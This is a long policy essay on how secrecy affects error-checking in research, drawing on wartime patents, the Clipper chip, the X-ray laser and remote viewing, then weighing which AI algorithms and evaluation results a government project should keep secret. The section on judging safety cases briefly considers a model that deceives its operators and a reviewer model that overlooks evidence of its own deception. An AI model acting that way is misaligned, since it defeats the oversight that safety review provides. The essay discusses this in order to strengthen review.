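The best measurement of what secrecy does to later research comes from patents. In July 1940, Congress passed a forerunner of the Invention Secrecy Act, which let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep their applications secret. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the roughly 11,200 orders that followed. They covered about one in 25 of the applications filed during the war, including some for radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

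Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones isn't enough to measure the damage from secrecy, because officials chose the important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret ones more than 1.5 times as often as typical patents from the same field and year, so a naive comparison would make secrecy appear to increase an invention's influence.

Gross, an economist at Duke University, got round this by using the programme's end date. The government cancelled nearly all the orders at once on November 30, 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from early 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, then tested whether the gap differed for inventions that had been secret longer. He used archival records to identify 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979.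 He left out patents from the atomic bomb project, most of which stayed secret after 1945. He also had a comparison group of 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but not restricted.

Across the whole sample, he found no clear effect on whether later patents cited an invention. He did find one among companies and inventors who had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency in charge of wartime military research. In that group, secret inventions from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited eventually than those from 1940, after allowing for the general difference between those years. There was no such pattern for inventions that officials considered making secret but did not, or for companies' citations of their own earlier patents. The latter makes sense, since a company already knows its own secrets.

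Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret invention, and the gap then faded. Gross interprets this as a lost generation of follow-on work. Other inventors returned to the ideas, but several years late.

Companies that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and for those without a government customer. Some may have kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets, but Gross thinks this is less likely, because large companies would then have reacted more than small ones. He also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patents. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained almost none of the terms from secret patents.

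The orders kept the inventions out of public view, as the government wanted. New technical words from secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in books during the war, and their use jumped in 1945. This pattern is not evidence of what foreign spies knew, however.

Gross measured how much other people built on an invention, not how many errors they found in it, but both depend on outsiders being able to read the work. The most useful finding for an AI project may be that secrecy had no detectable effect on inventions by the research agency's contractors. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to other trusted firms, which may have helped the research continue. The sharing may not be the whole explanation, because contractors, unlike other companies, also had a guaranteed customer.

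### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while leaving the police a way to listen. Each chip had its own key, and two agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing that call's key, which police could unlock with the two agencies' help. The chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it received a valid block. The NSA classified the cipher, called Skipjack, and the details of the block.

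Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way round the police access. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the NSA invited him to its headquarters, gave him sample cards containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. He couldn't see inside the chip, so he sent it altered blocks and recorded which ones it accepted. The chip judged a block by a checksum only 16 bits long, so a block of random data had a one in 65,536 chance of passing. By guessing repeatedly, a computer would find a fake block that the other chip accepted but the police couldn't use, after about 28 minutes on average. The two users would still have the full protection of the cipher.

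Blaze wrote up the flaw in April 1994, a year after the government announced the chip, and *The New York Times* soon put it on the front page. He needed a device to experiment on and permission to talk about it, but he didn't need any secret documents.

Secrecy doesn't seem to have caused the flaw. NIST, the standards institute promoting the system, replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the police access. It added that hardly anybody would wait 28 minutes to make a telephone call. If NIST was right, the designers knew about the weakness, and secrecy kept it from the people deciding whether to buy or support the system. Blaze thinks the Clipper chip would have failed even without his discovery, because it needed expensive hardware and a central store of keys that would have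 attracted thieves.

NIST had also invited 11 outside experts to examine the secret cipher, and five accepted. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) found no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher in the next 30 to 40 years. They met for three days in June and three in July, with some individual work in between. They admitted that a review on the scale of the NSA's own would have taken many years, so they concentrated on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. NSA staff briefed them on the police-access block, but the reviewers left the wider system for a later report. Their July report therefore did not cover the weakness that Blaze described nine months later.

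Their verdict on the cipher has held up. The government declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998, and Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported results a day later, after several hours of analysis, in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*. Within about a week they had broken a variant that left out three of the cipher's 320 exclusive-or operations, as they reported in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR*. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full version. The outsiders learned a lot quickly, mostly that the NSA's secret work had been good.

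### The X-ray laser

Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent much of the 1980s trying to build a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. It would fire beams of X-rays at Soviet missiles in the instant before the explosion destroyed it. The laser was part of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, often called Star Wars.

Measuring the beam in an underground test was difficult because the explosion also affected the instruments. One instrument recorded how brightly reflectors glowed when the laser struck them. After a test in December 1983, Livermore scientist George Maenchen warned in a memo that the bomb itself might be making the reflectors glow. Physicists at Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory, later found the same problem. Livermore briefed officials on its results in June 1985 and had to give them revised figures in July, according to *SDI Program* (1986), a report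 by GAO, the investigative agency that works for Congress.

The corrected figures therefore came about a year and a half after Maenchen's warning. Scientists with clearances found the error, and GAO noted that all the critics named in the press were participants in the programme or peer reviewers. Secrecy may have slowed the correction, since university physicists who knew about such instruments couldn't look at the data. It did not cause the faulty measurement, which was a hard technical problem. GAO agreed with the government that the instrument had no "design flaw", but couldn't give its reasons in an unclassified report, so readers couldn't check that conclusion.

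The claims about the laser in Washington took longer to correct. In December 1984, Edward Teller, the physicist who had helped found Livermore, wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze about a more advanced version of the laser, saying that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. This version had not undergone a nuclear test. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons programme, drafted a letter telling Nitze that such a weapon was "Not impossible, but very unlikely." The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send it, and he didn't. Batzel had discouraged a similar letter to Reagan's science adviser a year earlier. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985.

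GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) complicates the story of Woodruff as a lone honest scientist. GAO found that he and other managers had made claims similar to most of those he objected to. He had also briefed Nitze in person for about two hours. When GAO asked Livermore scientists who knew the programme whether Teller's statements were accurate, they disagreed with one another. The Scientist (1989) reported that a congressman called the GAO report biased and demanded a retraction, which GAO refused.

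Batzel objected that the letter to Nitze discussed budgets, which the laboratory was supposed to raise through the Energy Department. The director of an open laboratory might also discourage awkward letters, but a physicist there could have published the criticism, whereas Woodruff's was about secret work. The dispute became public only after the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the measurement problem in November 1985. Thirty members of Congress then asked for a delay in the next test, and the Pentagon refused, according to the newspaper's *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*. When Woodruff's complaint came out two years later, the energy secretary said that scientists should fight such things out inside the laboratory, as reported in *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

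A smaller dispute at Livermore shows the harm from secrecy more clearly. In 1985, Lowell Wood, a protégé of Teller's, wrote to *The Wall Street Journal* that the laboratory's free-electron laser, which needs no bomb, had recently produced more than 1,000 megawatts of peak power. The Los Angeles Times' *Spate of Highly Publicized Tests* reports that several informed people thought his figures were wrong but couldn't give the right ones because they were classified. Andrew Sessler, a physicist who worked on the laser, complained to Batzel that Wood wasn't on the team and hadn't spoken to its leaders. The team had not been allowed to publish its results, so the public had only Wood's figures and the team could not correct them.

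This problem could easily arise in an AI project. A leader might announce that a secret model had passed every safety test while the testers who doubted that claim had to keep quiet. An agency can reduce the risk by declassifying the evidence against a claim whenever it lets somebody make that claim in public.

### Remote viewing

In 1972, the CIA began paying physicists at the Stanford Research Institute to study remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe a distant place by psychic means. The Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency later took over most of the work, including attempts to use psychics as spies. The programme lasted until 1995 and cost about $20 million.

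Part of the research was public, which allows a rough comparison. The Stanford physicists Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff published some early results in *Nature* in 1974. In their experiments, judges tried to match each psychic's description to the right location. David Marks and Richard Kammann, two psychologists in New Zealand, obtained some of the transcripts and reported in *Nature* in 1978 that these contained clues to the order of the sessions, such as references to places visited earlier. A judge with a list of locations in order could use the clues to make correct matches without any psychic ability. Targ and Puthoff's side replied that the effect remained after the clues were removed, and the argument continued in the journal for years.

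The classified work did not get a comparable public examination until 1995, when the CIA asked the American Institutes for Research to evaluate the programme. The institute brought in Jessica Utts, a statistician sympathetic to the research, and Ray Hyman, a sceptical psychologist. They agreed that the psychics in recent laboratory experiments had scored better than chance would explain. Utts concluded that psychic ability was real. Hyman objected that the experiments might contain undiscovered flaws and that independent laboratories needed to repeat them. One weakness was that the same person, the programme's principal investigator, had judged the matches in many of the experiments.

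The institute's report, *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (1995), was more decisive about the spying. It found that the psychics' information was too vague to use and had never guided an intelligence operation, and the CIA ended the programme.

Critics of the open research published their objections within four years, but the secret programme went on for 23. Hyman thought secrecy had kept other scientists from scrutinising the work and trying to replicate it. But secrecy can't be the only reason the programme lasted so long. Anybody in the government could have read the 1978 criticism in *Nature*, and the sponsors kept paying for another 17 years. They were also slow to ask whether the psychics had ever produced anything useful, which they could have checked without telling outsiders.

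### How well secret science can check itself

Secret science can have many of the institutions that make open science work. In *Secret Science* (2000), the historian Peter Westwick studies the national laboratories that the US Atomic Energy Commission ran after the Second World War. The laboratories' scientists had classified conferences, journals and reports, and they reviewed and criticised one another's work. Westwick concludes that they formed a working scientific community in secret. Research on controlled fusion, for example, began in secret in the early 1950s, and groups from several laboratories met regularly to compare results before the government opened the field in 1958.

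The cases above support him in part. Livermore's own staff and its rival at Los Alamos found the problem with the X-ray measurements. The NSA had dozens of people try to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. Brickell and colleagues report that these included less experienced analysts who had not been influenced by past approaches. Few academic papers probably get such a thorough review before publication.

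This kind of checking needs a large secret community with several independent institutions. The nuclear laboratories employed thousands of cleared scientists, and Livermore exists partly because Teller and others wanted competition for Los Alamos. A secret AI project with one site, one director and strict compartments would have no rival laboratory to check its work unless the government deliberately created one. Strict compartments would also prevent the kind of exchange Westwick describes. The same number of secrets can therefore lead to very different amounts of error, depending on how freely cleared people can talk to one another.

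Even officials inside the classification system have thought it kept too many secrets. In 1970, the physicist Frederick Seitz chaired a task force on secrecy for the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Teller was a member. The *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Secrecy* estimated that classified technical information was unlikely to stay secret for five years and that others might well learn it within one. The task force thought the government could usefully cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90%. Some members thought the country might gain more than it lost from complete openness, though the task force accepted that this wasn't practical. The task force also warned that secret laboratories were having trouble recruiting the best scientists, and it cited microwave electronics and computing as fields where the United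 States had taken a strong lead after releasing its wartime research.

The task force relied on its members' judgment, and its examples don't prove that openness created the American lead. Its estimate of how fast secrets escape is also more pessimistic than Gross's evidence, which suggests that many inventions stayed out of the public literature for years. Both could be right, since a foreign intelligence service can learn a secret long before it is published. In that case, secrecy keeps the information from the country's own scientists but not from its rival.

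Congress later set up a commission, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, to study secrecy across the whole government. Its unanimous *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997) described secrecy as a form of regulation in which officials restrict what citizens may know without having to weigh the drawbacks. It found that excessive secrecy left policymakers badly informed and made them harder to hold to account. It also argued that the government would protect its important secrets better if it kept fewer secrets overall. The commission wanted Congress to pass a law setting the principles for classification, but Congress has still not done so.

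The two bodies agreed that the government classified too much, but neither offered a way to measure the damage from a particular decision. Knowing that 90% of secrets are unnecessary does little to help an official decide whether to classify or release one AI result, because that result might be in the other 10%.

### Judging a safety case in a small group

Only a few dozen people might read a safety case for a secret AI model before it reaches those who approve the model's use. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo expects the White House to hesitate to bring in outside experts, since each one might leak. He guesses that the openness he proposes would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into analysing safety cases. Nobody has tested his estimate, and more brainpower may not find proportionally more errors. The first few competent critics may catch most of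 the obvious mistakes. Extra readers would matter most for subtle mistakes, which each person has only a small chance of noticing.

Experience also corrects safety cases less than it corrects most secret science. A weapons laboratory eventually explodes its bomb underground and measures the result, and Blaze could find out in half an hour whether his fake block worked. A safety case may claim that a model will not deceive its operators in situations that haven't happened yet. The model can behave well for months whether or not that claim is true, and the damage may be done by the time an event disproves the claim. Reviewers therefore have to find most errors through argument, the kind of checking that secrecy weakens most.

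The small group may also have reasons to approve the model. Its members work for the project, a rival country may be close behind, and their leaders may already have promised results to the president, much as Teller did with the X-ray laser. Cleared panels and embedded evaluators can add independent readers, but there will never be many of them.

A secret project could use AI reviewers, but current models may not judge research well enough. The project could run thousands of copies of a model on its own secure computers, without having to clear reviewers or worry that they would talk to journalists. Baig, Joren and Benton tested part of this idea in *TASTE* (2026), which gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50%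 for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing.

Newer models have not closed the gap. They scored near chance or below it when Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), even though models improved greatly at mathematics and programming over the same period. In those fields a computer can often check an answer automatically, and developers can use such checks to train the next model, but there is no automatic check for whether a safety proposal is good.

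A majority vote of many weak reviewers can be more accurate than one strong reviewer, but only if the weak reviewers make different mistakes. If 13 independent reviewers were each right 60% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 77% of the time, the same as one human in the test. Thirteen copies of one model are far from independent. They learned from the same data and will often accept the same bad argument, so their majority vote may be hardly more accurate than a single copy. Models from different companies would probably make more varied mistakes, though a secret project might not want to show its safety case to a competitor's model, even if that model ran on the project's own computers.

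The test also provides only limited evidence about safety cases. Choosing the more promising of two research ideas is a matter of taste, and the experts' labels are opinions. Finding a specific flaw is a different task. A model might notice that an argument relies on an experiment that used the wrong version of the system. A human could confirm this in a few minutes, even if the model also raised fifty worthless objections. AI reviewers could therefore help by raising objections well before anybody should trust them to decide whether a safety case is sound.

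Another difficulty arises if the reviewer is the model that the safety case is about, or a closely related model. A model that was deceiving its developers would have a reason to overlook evidence of the deception. The project could test its reviewers by planting flaws in old safety cases and comparing how many the reviewers find with how many human readers find. It could publish those scores without revealing anything about the secret model, which would give outsiders some idea of how much the lack of human readers mattered in the actual review.

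## Deciding whether algorithms can and should be secret

Keeping an algorithm secret prevents outsiders from critiquing it, so a project needs to know what it gains from secrecy. The benefit depends on how much the algorithm would help a rival and how soon the rival will have it anyway. Proposals for government AI projects disagree about whether to keep algorithms secret more than about anything else. Aschenbrenner wants strong protection for algorithms years before model weights need it, while the AI 2040 plan would publish nearly all algorithms.

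### How an idea gets out

A researcher who joins another company can take an algorithm along without copying a file, just by remembering which of two approaches worked. Trading firms have the same problem, and some pay departing employees to stay away from competitors for months. California, where several leading AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. A government can bind cleared staff to secrecy, but they will still know which experiments aren't worth running after they leave.

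A product can also reveal that a method exists. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid the full reasoning from users. Competitors still learned that such training worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, and a paper explaining its training method. A project that never releases its models avoids this kind of leak.

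Other people may also find the same idea on their own. In the autumn of 1945, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the atomic bomb works and publish the details, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. They opposed scientific secrecy, but the War Department disagreed. Rediscovery is probably easier in AI, where several rich companies are working on the same problems and have read the same papers.

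### The physicists' silence of 1939 and 1940

The main precedent for keeping algorithms secret is physicists' attempt to censor themselves. It began with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed sharing dangerous results only with physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and found the idea of secrecy alien, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

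In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi, who thought a chain reaction unlikely, answered "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was investigating the same question. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy, so the French had little reason to take Szilard's letter seriously.

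By mid-March the Columbia group had found the neutrons, and Germany had invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication, but Joliot's team published the same finding a few days later. Szilard's friends then telegraphed Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, and that the journals hold them. Meanwhile, laboratories in four countries would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington agreed to cooperate.

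The French refused because they doubted that everybody would comply and feared losing the credit they needed to raise money for nuclear power. They also didn't believe that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. One refusal was enough to end the scheme, and both groups published. That April, the German chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to their War Office about the new physics.

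Self-censorship worked better in 1940, with Europe at war. Fermi agreed not to publish his measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper on a route to the element now called plutonium, and the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to check papers on fission before American journals printed them. By then the basic discoveries were public, so the physicists were withholding later steps, which led more directly to a bomb and were probably the ones most worth hiding. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

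The carbon measurement is the usual example of successful secrecy. In the account that Mark and Scher quote, withholding it left the Germans with a wrong measurement that led them to reject graphite. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They argue that Walther Bothe, who made the German measurement in January 1941, was wrong about pure carbon but right that the graphite available to him was unsuitable for a reactor.

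Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can spoil graphite. A colleague had told Bothe that tests of graphite showed no boron, so Bothe blamed the carbon for the absorption. Several months later Wilhelm Hanle found about seven parts per million of boron in the same Siemens graphite, more than in any graphite Fermi considered. Bothe apparently never heard about Hanle's result directly. EPJ H's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* reports that Fermi's tests in January 1941 were just as discouraging. Graphite became practical in the United States only after an unusually pure petroleum coke was discovered in Pennsylvania later that year. Siemens had lost its supply of American coke in January 1940.

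Withholding Fermi's number therefore probably achieved less than people usually claim. Bothe might have suspected impurities sooner if he had seen the number, and a Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. But Germany would still have needed a way to make tonnes of it. A training method is likewise of limited use to a rival without the chips and data to apply it.

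### What a secret is worth in months

An official can estimate what a secret method is worth by comparing it with the general rate of progress. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a method that cuts it by a factor of g is worth 12 × ln g / ln r months of general progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that r, the factor by which efficiency grows each year, is about 6. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, then calculated how much less computing power later models needed to reach the same ability. At that rate, if the project finds a method that doubles efficiency, a rival that is otherwise level would need 12 × 0.693 / 1.792, or about 4.6, months of ordinary progress to catch up. It would catch up in three months if it found the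 method by then.

The table shows how many months a rival needs to reach the project's present efficiency when the secret method doubles it.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Rival never finds the method | Rival finds it after 6 months | Rival finds it after 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 16-fold | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

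The project keeps advancing during those months. If the rival never finds the method and nothing replaces it, the project stays 4.6 months ahead at the sixfold rate. A secret can therefore keep a project a few months ahead for years. More often, a better method probably makes the old one obsolete.

The rate of progress is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues based their figure on three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave yearly gains of about 4×, 5× and 20×. Their estimates range from 1× (no progress) to 50×. The threefold rate in the table is close to the older estimate that RAND cites. The two highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper measures how quickly developers find ways to match an existing model's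 ability with less computing power. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of it objects that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods.

The catch-up rate seems more relevant to a rival that is behind, because that rival is also trying to match an existing model. But companies catch up partly by learning from one another's papers and models. If they all kept their methods secret, the rate would probably fall and each secret would be worth more, so using today's rate may undervalue broad secrecy.

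A method's value also depends on how much computing power its user has. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, one method improves efficiency 1.1 times in a small run and 4 times in a run with 100,000 times the computing power. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the method would be worth less than three weeks of progress to a developer limited to the small run and more than nine months to one capable of the large run. An official should therefore estimate the gain at the scale the rival can reach.

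Some of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, and a project can guard a dataset much as it guards weights. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main value of new designs was to make very large training runs possible.

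### How long a rival takes

Evidence on how fast methods spread is limited. Ho and colleagues think that several leading companies are probably only a few months apart in ability, but these companies may have reached similar ability through different methods or by buying more chips. The four months DeepSeek took are a better measure of how fast one important method spread. However, OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models, which, if true, would explain part of the speed.

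Copying the basic idea may be much quicker than getting its full benefit. In comments on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount only in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic may have started large-scale training in reasoning a year later. Others credit AI agents that help with programming, and the data are too sparse to show which explanation is right.

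*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) also found signs that methods spread slowly between developers. The study compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, allowing for computing power and release date. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as small developers, which suggests that rivals had not copied everything. Efficiency also varied greatly among a single company's models, so even people who know a method may struggle to repeat its success.

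A delay of three months to a year seems a reasonable planning assumption for a method whose existence is public. Keeping a method that doubles efficiency secret would then gain three to five months at the sixfold rate.

### Whether to guard them

The argument for guarding algorithms is that a stolen model goes out of date, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, strengthened this argument in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), where he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, so the Biden administration's abandoned export control on model weights would not have covered them.

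Mertens and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing 80% to 90% of performance differences among the best models to computing power. Their data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. For some closed models they used outside estimates of computing power, and Kaplan says that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. The result was similar without those estimates, but excluding them meant dropping some of the most important models. Kaplan's evidence deserves more weight for current models because it is more recent and comes from inside a leading company, though it covers only that company. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

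Advocates of openness argue that algorithms leak anyway and that outsiders need them to judge safety. The claim about leaks is weaker than it looks, since even AI 2040 predicts that little would leak if researchers agreed to be confined to the site.

The claim about safety is better supported. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust much of METR's reasoning without seeing the evidence for it, even though much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

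Reviewers need to know only some of a project's algorithms. To judge whether a model might deceive its operators, they need to know what its training rewarded and whether people can read its reasoning, but seldom how the project filtered its web pages or arranged its calculations on the chips. A company can also reveal its rate of progress without revealing its methods. Kaplan did this by publishing a curve showing how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training, following a similar disclosure by OpenAI.

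The project should decide separately for each method whether to keep it secret. It could keep an efficiency method secret if the gain is large and nobody else seems close to finding it, and publish whatever outsiders need to check a safety claim. A blanket rule to classify algorithms would cover thousands of small tricks worth a few days each. It would also have no effect on a private laboratory that found the same trick with its own money.

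### A method that improves both safety and capability

Deciding whether to keep each method secret is hardest when a method makes a model both safer and more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique to make AI systems follow human intentions, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

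Suppose a government project finds a way to train models to reason in short, plain steps. Monitoring software then catches deception much more often, and training takes half the computing power. The project could place the method by working through four questions:

1. Can it publish the safety finding without the efficiency gain? It might describe the style of reasoning and the monitoring results but withhold the training schedule that saves computing power. This works only if outsiders can still test the safety claim on other models.
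2. If it can't separate them, how many months would secrecy gain? The answer is the shorter of the method's worth in general progress and the time until the rival is likely to find it.
3. What would be lost by withholding the safety finding? Outsiders couldn't properly check a safety case that relied on it, and other developers, including the rival, would go on training models that are harder to monitor.
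4. What would the project do with the months it gained? An official should be able to name something, such as repairing flaws in power-grid software before a rival's model can find them.

If the project can't separate the two benefits, it should publish unless the months gained by secrecy would allow something specific that matters more than the safety loss. In the example, halving the computing power is worth 4.6 months at the sixfold rate. If two other laboratories are close to the same idea, secrecy might gain only three. Three months with no particular use wouldn't justify hiding a better way to catch deception.

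The answer could change if the method made training ten times as efficient and nobody else seemed close to finding it. It would then be worth about 15 months. If the power-grid repairs needed a year, the official could classify the method for that year, show it to cleared reviewers from outside the project, and reconsider the decision sooner if somebody else published the method.

The weakest part of the test is the guess about when a rival will find the method. Researchers who want credit for a paper may estimate a date that is too early, and security staff may estimate one that is too late. The project could record both groups' estimates before it decides, then compare them with when a rival actually finds the method. After a few years it would have its own record of how long its secrets last.

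## Deciding what to publish of safety research and evaluations

A project that classifies only its model weights and security measures still can't publish everything its testers produce. A test of whether a model can break into a power company might yield both working attack code and a score that Congress needs to know. An official who treats the evaluation as a single item must either keep the score secret or release the attack code. It is better to judge each part separately by the harm it would do if it got out.

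### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose the project tests whether a model can take over a water company's network. The evaluation consists of criteria, a method, test items, results and the decision that follows.

The criteria state what testers are looking for and how much of it counts as dangerous. For example, a model might fail if it gets from one employee's email account to the controls of a water company's pumps, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. Developers would learn from this what the government is likely to object to, while a hostile intelligence service would learn little, since it already knows that water companies are targets. A criterion should stay secret if it reveals a weakness that only the government knows about, such as a flaw in one make of pump controller. A developer might also tune a model to score just below a published threshold, but that is hard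 without seeing the test items.

An evaluation's method covers the tools the model gets, the number of attempts, the grading and whether the testers have removed the model's safeguards. A score means little without these details. If a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Testers could truthfully report that it nearly always fails, or that it will probably succeed if given 100 attempts. Most methods are safe to publish, but some include techniques for getting a model to do dangerous work, such as prompts that defeat its safeguards.

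Test items are the particular networks, questions or software that the model is tested on. They need the most protection, for two reasons that require different rules.

Evaluation results range from a single score to a full record of what the model did. The record of a successful break-in is close to a set of instructions, so it needs much more protection than the score. A score mainly helps an attacker choose a model, and the harm depends on who can get that model. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released for anyone to download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of an Anthropic model released four months earlier, and warns that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop software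 exploits. An attacker could find this out by downloading the model, so hiding the result would mostly have kept it from companies deciding whether to use GLM-5.2. The same score for an unreleased American model might help a foreign intelligence service choose which model to steal.

The decision is what the government or the developer does next, such as releasing the model, delaying it or limiting who can use it. This is usually impossible to hide. When the government put export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, every customer noticed, because the controls effectively took the models off the market (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that classification should protect specific technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.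 That seems right unless the model's existence is secret.

### Two reasons to withhold test items

Some test items would be dangerous to publish. They might contain an unpatched flaw in software that hospitals use, or the missing step in making a nerve agent. Others are harmless, but they stop working as a test once models have trained on them.

DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISI, shows how a developer can guard against models learning a test without classifying it. Its 600 questions cover procedures that could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 leading models on the test and published the main findings, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It withheld the questions because models learn tests that circulate widely, its head of policy said. The models were right about half the time, and the best about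 67% of the time. They usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. NIST, CAISI's parent, took a similar approach with a platform that grades models on exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

To keep test questions out of training data, a project has to stop everyone, including well-meaning scientists, from posting them online. An ordinary confidentiality agreement can do this, so a professor without a clearance can still check the questions for mistakes. The project can publish them when it retires the test. It can also check for leaks by writing new questions of the same difficulty. If a model does much better on the old ones, it has probably seen them.

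Test items that are dangerous to read need stronger protection, and they stay dangerous after the test is retired. The project can't publish an item that reveals a flaw until somebody repairs the flaw, and a recipe for a nerve agent may never become safe to publish.

An official might try to classify harmless test items by arguing that publishing them would spoil the test and leave the government unable to recognise a dangerous model. This argument might satisfy the damage condition in Obama's order if replacing the test would take a year. It is weak for a set of written questions that experts could replace in a few weeks.

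*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) gives a better argument for classifying a cyber benchmark, although Hickok is a critic of the policy. Secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. This is a good reason to classify the test items and the results for each item, but not the threshold, which wouldn't show an adversary which exploits are in the test.

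### The classified benchmark and the halt to publication

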